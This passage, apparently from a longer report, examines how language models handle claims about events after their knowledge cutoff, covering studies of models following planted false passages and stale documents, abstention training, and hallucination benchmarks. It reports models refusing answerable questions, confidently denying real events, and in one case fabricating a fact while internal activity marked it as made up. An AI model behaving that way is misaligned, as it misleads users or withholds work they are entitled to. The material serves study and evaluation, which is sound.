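$$\text{odds after the report} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{false})}.$$

Suppose a model whose knowledge ends in September 2024 hears in January 2026 that US forces have captured Maduro. All the numbers here are illustrative. Say the model would have put the chance of this at 1 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 99. If the capture were real, 1,000 in every million conversations might mention it. If it weren't, perhaps 10 in a million would, as jokes, rumours, fiction or tests. The report is then 100 times as common if the event is real, so the odds become

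$$\frac{1}{99} \times 100 \approx 1.01,$$

or a probability of about 50 per cent. One sentence from a user has turned a remote possibility into an even chance.

Suppose the user then pastes in a newspaper article. If half of the users with a true story would do this when challenged, but only one in twenty of those with a false story would produce a convincing fake, the article multiplies the odds by another factor of 10 and raises the probability to about 91 per cent. These rates have to be for users who have already made the claim, because someone who invents a capture is more likely than most people to invent an article too.

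The result depends heavily on the inputs. If false reports were ten times as common, the user's sentence would raise the probability to only 9 per cent, and the article would then raise it to 50 per cent. But the article raises the probability under any plausible inputs. Gemini 3 responded as if a false claim would come with evidence just as good as a true one, which would make every likelihood ratio 1, so no evidence from a user could change the probability.

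The same method gives different advice for different claims. These numbers are illustrative too:

| The user's claim | Chance before | How many times as common if true | Chance after | Reasonable reply without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is 2025 (to a model with a January 2025 cutoff) | 95% | 20 | 99.7% | Accept it |
| Machado has won the Nobel Peace Prize | 3% | 100 | 76% | Answer on that basis, noting that the news comes from the user |
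| US forces have captured Maduro | 1% | 100 | 50% | Suspend judgement and discuss what would follow if it is true |
| A healthy film star of 50 has died | 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% | Don't repeat it as fact, and mention that such hoaxes are common |
| Carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | Disagree and explain the evidence |

A model that can search should look up the prize, the capture and the death, because the result could change its reply. It doesn't need to search before accepting the year or defending climate science, though a source might help persuade the user.

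Flat denial suits only the last claim. Under Kalai and colleagues' 90 per cent confidence threshold, which applies when a wrong answer loses nine points, a model could also deny the film star's death. But "I have no record of this, and death hoaxes are common" warns the user just as well as "she is alive", and it stays true if she has died.

### What models do with a passage

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) measures how often models follow a text they are given rather than what they remember. It uses 3,629 questions about dated news events, such as whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020. Of these, 1,827 cover January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 cover November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study.

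Each question came with three news-style passages of similar length. One supported the correct answer, one supported a plausible false answer, and one left the question open. Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage, to find out what each model knew. They then compared several prompts, mainly these two:

- **Baseline** tells the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they conflict, to give the answer it believes.
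- **Verify** tells it to check first that the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain.

The table shows how each model's results changed from Baseline to Verify, in per cent:

| Model | Followed a false passage, events before cutoff | Followed a false passage, events after cutoff | Correct with a true passage, events after cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
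| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 → 86.8 | 93.4 → 89.0 | 82.7 → 63.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 → 86.8 | 88.8 → 76.9 | 82.0 → 62.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 → 91.6 | 94.1 → 94.0 | 86.6 → 82.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 → 74.8 | 92.0 → 91.2 | 86.9 → 78.0 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 → 87.0 | 80.5 → 94.2 | 86.2 → 83.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6 → 60.9 | 71.6 → 56.0 |

For events before the cutoff, the request to check made every model more likely to accept false passages. OpenAI's o4-mini could answer without a passage that Biden had picked Xavier Becerra. Given a false passage naming Julian Castro, it still answered Becerra under Baseline but switched to Castro under Verify. The increase was larger on questions that a model could answer correctly without a passage (60 percentage points for o4-mini, against 41 on the rest). Verify also made models reject true passages. When GPT-5.1 was given true passages about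 events before the cutoff, its accuracy fell from 92.3 to 62.5 per cent, mostly because it abstained.

Without a passage, the models correctly answered only 1 to 10 per cent of the questions about events after the cutoff, so they had little information to check a false passage against. Following the passage made some sense, since a believable news report is better than nothing. But most of the models couldn't tell true passages from false ones. Under Baseline, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer for 92 per cent of the false passages and the correct answer for 87 per cent of the true ones.

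Verify made three models more sceptical about later events, mainly by making them abstain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped following 247 false passages and abstained on 243 of those questions. It also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from a true passage under Baseline.

Verify tells the model both to check the passage and to give it priority. To separate the effects of these instructions, Lai and Huang used 902 of the later questions to test a prompt that gives the passage priority without asking for a check. The five models they tested this way followed 97 or 98 per cent of the false passages, more than under either Baseline or Verify. Checking therefore helped, but for o4-mini it removed only 1.8 of the 15.1 percentage points that the priority rule had added. A prompt that instead asks the model to weigh the passage against its own knowledge cut o4-mini's rate to 69 per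 cent and barely changed the others. Lai and Huang didn't try that prompt with true passages, so we don't know whether it would make models follow fewer of those too.

Another prompt warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and tells the model to prioritise its own knowledge. For events before the cutoff, it restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers that Verify had replaced with false ones, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. On the 902 questions about events after the cutoff, o4-mini followed 75.2 per cent of the false passages under this prompt, compared with 82.3 per cent under Baseline, and its accuracy with true passages fell by 2.5 percentage points.

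The prompt tells the model that a passage contradicting its knowledge is probably wrong. That looks like a good default, but it would be risky for facts that change. The advice works for Biden's choice of Becerra as health secretary in December 2020, which will always be true. But the same advice would lead a model that remembers Maduro as president to reject an accurate report of his capture. FutureBench mostly asks about dated events, so it hardly tests this problem.

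The study has other limits. Its passages name no source, so the models couldn't give a newspaper more weight than a rumour. Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and marked the answers, and no human checked the marking, though GPT-5.1's marks matched 92 per cent of those in a sample of 200. All six models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

Models accepted nearly everything in FutureBench, but ChatGPT rejected evidence from the New York Times. One difference is that Lai and Huang supplied the passage before the model answered, while Karpathy and Earp showed their evidence to a model that had already taken a position. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the climate tests had also taken a position before they changed their answers.

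### Neither confirming nor denying

In its prompts, Anthropic has instructed Claude neither to confirm nor to deny events after its cutoff that it can't verify. The rule works best for the report of Maduro's capture. A model that can't search and has only the user's word can fairly estimate an even chance that the event happened, and "I can't tell whether this happened" expresses that estimate well. Had ChatGPT followed this rule, it would not have told Wired's journalists that the news was false.

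For Machado's prize, the rule would have prevented the worst of the exchange, including the advice that the New York Times should print a correction. It would also have allowed a useful answer. Earp wanted to know why Machado had won, and ChatGPT could have described her work in the Venezuelan opposition as the likely reason. But the rule doesn't account for evidence. Once Earp had quoted the newspaper, the prize was very probably real, and a model that stayed just as neutral would have been too sceptical.

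Karpathy's date shows a bigger weakness. A model that neither confirms nor denies that it is 2025 is little help to someone planning next week. It should work from the most likely year instead.

The rule also depends on the model recognising which claims concern later events. Carbon dioxide's role in the climate was settled long before any chatbot's cutoff, so staying neutral about it would be a milder form of the surrender that UNESCO and University College London found. A user could try to exploit the rule by presenting an old falsehood as news, such as a claim that scientists overturned the finding last month. The model can't rule out a new paper, but it can point to the decades of evidence that the paper would have to explain away.

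FutureBench shows the drawback of staying neutral about every report. A model that never accepted an unverified passage would avoid every planted answer about later events, but it would also miss every correct answer that only a true passage could supply. Lai and Huang allowed models only to answer or abstain, but in a conversation a model can also say where its information comes from. ChatGPT could have answered Earp's question without confirming or denying the news by saying, "According to the article you quoted, Machado won the prize. That would be after my information ends."

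## Do web search and training to decline solve the problem?

With web search, a model can check what users say about recent events, and training it to decline gives it an alternative to guessing. Each remedy prevents many errors but also causes others.

### Four steps to a current answer

Search helps only if the model notices that the answer may have changed, decides to search, finds a current page and believes that page over its memory. The chance that all this happens is the product of the chances at each step:

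$$P(\text{search works}) = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{search}} \times p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{believe}}.$$

If a search depends on four independent steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time, it succeeds about 81 per cent of the time. When search fails, the model may still answer correctly from memory, but not if the fact has changed since the cutoff. With a plainly worded question such as "Who is the president of Brazil?", the model can fail at the first step, recognising that it needs to search.

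Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, avoided the first two steps by searching for every question. They tested models in April 2023 on 500 questions, divided by how often the answer changes. A fourth group had false premises, such as a question about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. (He wasn't allowed to play.) Their method sent each question to Google unchanged, then gave GPT-4 ten results, sorted from oldest to newest, and five worked examples. These are the percentages of correct answers under strict marking:

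| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer never changes | 64.3 | 94.4 |
| Changes over several years | 4.0 | 77.6 |
| Changes within a year or less | 12.0 | 59.2 |
| False premise | 33.9 | 71.0 |
| All | 28.6 | 75.6 |

Under strict marking, an answer failed if it contained any false or outdated claim. A disclaimer about the September 2021 cutoff was acceptable only if the fact had clearly not changed. When Vu and colleagues marked just the main answer, search raised GPT-4's score from 46.4 to 77.8 per cent, so about a third of the gain under strict marking came from fewer faults outside the main answer. Search also helped GPT-4 answer questions about fast-changing facts, 60 per cent of which it had refused without search.

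Even with a search every time, GPT-4 failed on about four in ten of those questions. It also seems to have made little use of the dates on the results, since removing the dates and other labels while keeping the results in order lowered the overall score by less than a point.

### When the page is out of date

Search engines return old pages as well as new ones. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested how an old page affects a model that already knows the current answer. They collected 317 questions on which official guidance or rules had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 on the policies of online platforms and 60 in software.

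They asked each question without a document and kept the ones the model got right. Then they asked again with one outdated document, a single line giving only a year and the old recommendation. On the medical questions, this made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abandon 30 per cent of its correct answers, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 abandon 37 per cent. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66 and 75 per cent.

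More knowledge didn't protect a model from outdated documents. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92 per cent of the questions correctly in each field. When given one outdated document, it changed 74 of its 83 correct answers in medicine, 12 of 46 in law, and 4 of 33 in software and platform policy.

The highest rates probably overstate the danger in an ordinary chatbot, since a model that follows an instruction to trust a document is partly behaving as it should. A real search also returns several pages, which may disagree. The rates of 30 and 37 per cent are more worrying because the prompt contained no such instruction and labelled the document only with its year.

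Given an up-to-date document and told to follow it, six open models corrected 97 to 100 per cent of the medical answers they had got wrong and kept all the right ones. They followed bad documents as well as good ones, much as the models in FutureBench followed both true and false passages.

Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether dates would help. For 50 of the changes, they showed four models the same old document twice, once with a date when it still applied and once with a date after it had been superseded. An ideal model would switch answers all 50 times. Given only the dates, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 switched a net 6 times and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 a net 7. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched 47 to 50 times.

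That second task is much easier, because the model only has to compare two dates. A page written in 2019 can't show that its advice was replaced in 2024, so the model has to learn this from a newer page or from memory. Publishers could help by marking old pages as superseded.

Even a suspicion that the document was old didn't always change the answer. In a separate test, the smaller Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but with the instruction to follow the document it still got 35 of 53 questions wrong. (It had also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its suspicion wasn't worth much.)

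A developer can try to filter out old pages before the model sees them. Ahmed and colleagues ranked documents by

$$0.5 \times \text{relevance} + 0.5 \times \text{recency} + 0.1 \times \text{sign of replacing older advice}.$$

When dates were accurate, the ranking lowered the share of correct answers that the retrieved document overturned. The drop was 4.6 to 10 percentage points, which still left the share between 53 and 61 per cent for the two models tested in law and medicine. When dates were missing, the ranking barely helped, and when they were wrong, it never picked the current document.

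### Teaching a model to give no answer

If search can't be relied on, the model should at least decline when it has no good answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to train small models to do this using TimeQA, a set of questions about facts at particular times. Each question comes with a passage, and some of the questions have no answer. Asked who the actress Anna Karina's husband was from 1966 to 1967, for example, GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, whom she didn't marry until 1968.

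The training had two stages. First, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 learned from step-by-step solutions written by OpenAI's o1, of which the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model tried questions and earned points:

| Model's reply | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "No Answer" | 0 | 1 |
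| An answer | Up to 2, depending on its match with the correct one | 0 |

(A reply in the right format earned another half point.)

The trained model gave exactly the right reply to 43.4 per cent of the easier questions and 35.8 per cent of the harder ones, beating the much larger GPT-4o by 3.5 and 5.8 percentage points. It scored slightly below o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

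It often declined or answered the wrong questions. Of the 322 easier questions with no answer, it declined 123 and answered 199. It also declined 228 questions that did have an answer, so almost two thirds of its refusals were mistakes.

Only 12.4 per cent of the training questions had no answer. When Zhou and colleagues raised that share to 50 per cent, the model learned to decline everything. Its score fell to 11.2 per cent, the share of test questions that had no answer.

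The points explain why. Let $u$ be the share of questions with no answer, and $s$ the average number of points the model earns when it attempts a question that has one. Always declining earns $u$ points per question and always answering earns $(1-u)s$, so declining pays better when

$$s < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

At 12.4 per cent the threshold is 0.14 points, which even a weak model can beat with partly right answers. At 50 per cent it is 1 point, and a model that can't yet score that high does better by giving up. Neither mix rewards the model enough for distinguishing the two kinds of question.

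The skill didn't transfer either. On SQuAD v2, a reading test unrelated to dates, the original model declined 1,266 of 1,531 unanswerable questions, but it was far too cautious and also declined 1,047 answerable ones. After the reinforcement learning on easier TimeQA questions, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions, which was far too few.

A deeper problem is that this training rewards a model for recognizing that a question has no answer, but a model asked about events after its cutoff needs to recognize that it lacks the answer. "Who won the election?" has an answer, so under these rules "No Answer" would earn nothing, while a lucky guess could earn 2 points.

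### When neither memory nor search has the answer

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested that second skill in *DeclineCraft*, using the video game Minecraft, which keeps getting new content. They gave models a searchable copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025 and asked 1,000 questions. The copy could answer 700 of them. The other 300 asked about later additions, for example how many armour points copper horse armour provides.

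The correct number is 4, but a model with only the old wiki should say that it doesn't know, as Gemma 4 did. Llama 3.3, answering without the wiki, made up 8. Qwen3 replied that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. ChatGPT made the same error when it denied Machado's Nobel Prize.

Thakur and colleagues ran 27 models, some of them both with and without a reasoning step, which made 40 versions in all. These are the averages, in per cent:

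| Use of the wiki | Admitted not knowing (later additions) | Denied that the thing exists (later additions) | Accuracy (answerable questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.1 | 32.4 | 24.3 |
| One search | 56.4 | 13.8 | 68.5 |
| Up to two more searches if the model wants them | 46.4 | 17.5 | 69.3 |

One search made models much more honest about what they didn't know, perhaps because a page that lists leather, iron, gold and diamond armour makes it easy to see that copper is missing. Further searches undid part of this gain and barely improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after more searches it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

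Reasoning before answering didn't reliably help. Without the wiki, it significantly lowered the rate of honest admissions in 8 of the 13 models where reasoning could be switched on or off, and raised it in none. Denials replaced many of the lost admissions. Larger models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date was clearly linked to admitting ignorance.

Three models trained to decline showed the same trade-off as Zhou and colleagues' model. Trust-Align 3B declined in 89.3 per cent of the cases where it should have, up from 35.7 per cent for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6 per cent of the questions whose answers were in the wiki. Gemma 4 31B, without such training, declined in 83.3 per cent of the cases where it should have and attempted 95.7 per cent of the answerable questions.

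The prompt included no warning that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether one would reduce the denials. A warning seems an obvious thing to try, although giving a model the date doesn't guarantee that it will reason from it. The test also covers only Minecraft, a narrow subject, and includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

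### How often current models guess

For those we have to turn to broader tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models answer without search. Its "hallucination rate" is

$$H = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}.$$

The denominator leaves out the questions that the model got right. A rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the answers are wrong. It means that when the model failed to give the correct answer, it gave a wrong one half of the time instead of declining. The rates in October and November 2026 varied enormously:

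| Model | Hallucination rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm also publishes an index, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48. If $A$ is the share of right answers and $H$ is the share of the remaining questions answered wrongly, the index divided by 100 is $A - H(1-A)$. Solving for $A$ shows that, out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong and declined the rest. Carbon got fewer right, about 59, but scored higher because it declined more often and got only about 5 wrong.

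A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model is good. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 1 per cent for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that can score this low by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, however little it knows. But the overall trend is good. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

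Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows how a model can improve and guess more at the same time. On the public part of the same test, Opus 5 gave right answers to 11 per cent more of the questions than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and wrong answers to 6 per cent more. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the change in score per 100 questions is

$$11 - 6L.$$

Opus 5 gains 5 points when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, but loses 7 when the penalty is three points. Whether it is the better model for answering questions without search therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

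Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. In an early version of the model, a tool that translates internal activity into text found instances where the model made up a fact while its internal activity represented the content as fabricated. Anthropic ran the tool mostly on conversations it had already flagged as concerning, so this doesn't show how common the problem is. The result fits Elbadry and colleagues' finding that a model's internal activity can contain a warning that doesn't appear in its answer.

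Opus 5 did almost perfectly on a different test of overconfidence, in which it had to read the documentation for an unfamiliar command-line tool before running a command. Training a model to check an available source may be easier than training it to doubt its own memory.

All these figures measure factual knowledge in general. A wrong answer on AA-Omniscience could be a stale fact, a confabulation or a mix-up, and the published rates don't separate them. We can't work out from them how often GPT-6.2 Astra names a former president as the current one.

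### A test a developer could run

A developer could measure that directly with sets of matched questions. Matching matters because a model may know more about one country or company than another. For a model with a September 2021 cutoff, tested in January 2023, one set might be:

| Type of fact | Question | Error to count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | What is the capital of Brazil? | Needless caveat: any remark about the cutoff |
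| Changing | Who is the president of Brazil? | Stale answer: Bolsonaro, given as the current president |
| After the cutoff | Why did Lula win the 2022 election? | False denial: a claim that he didn't win or that there was no election |
| Invented | Why did Lula withdraw from the 2022 election? | False acceptance: an explanation of why he withdrew |

The invented event is a control. Without it, a model that accepted every claim would get a perfect score on false denials. Similarly, only about half of the changing facts should have changed since the cutoff, so that a model can't score well by always answering that someone has left office.

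The answer "Bolsonaro, as of my last update" should count as stale, in line with Vu and colleagues' strict marking. An answer that also mentions the coming election, such as "Bolsonaro was president in September 2021, but an election was due in October 2022", should not count as stale.

The developer would ask every question four times: with neither the date nor search, with only the date, with only search, and with both. Comparing the first two settings shows whether the model uses the date. In the settings with search, the developer can check the logs for whether the model searched, what it found and whether its answer followed the page, and so see which of the four steps failed. To cover the problems in this section, the developer could add one run with an outdated page planted among the results and another with a search index that stops before the event.

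With 400 sets, about 200 of the changing facts would have changed. If the model gave stale answers to 20 per cent of those, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{200}} \approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points either way. The four main settings would produce 6,400 answers, which another model could mark if people checked a sample.

The developer should report the four error rates separately. A single total would hide the trade-off seen in Trust-Align 3B, and if stale answers were weighted heavily enough, a model could improve that total by adding a caveat to every answer.

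The answer key will go out of date too. Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. A developer who reruns the test without those reviews could mark a correct new answer as wrong.
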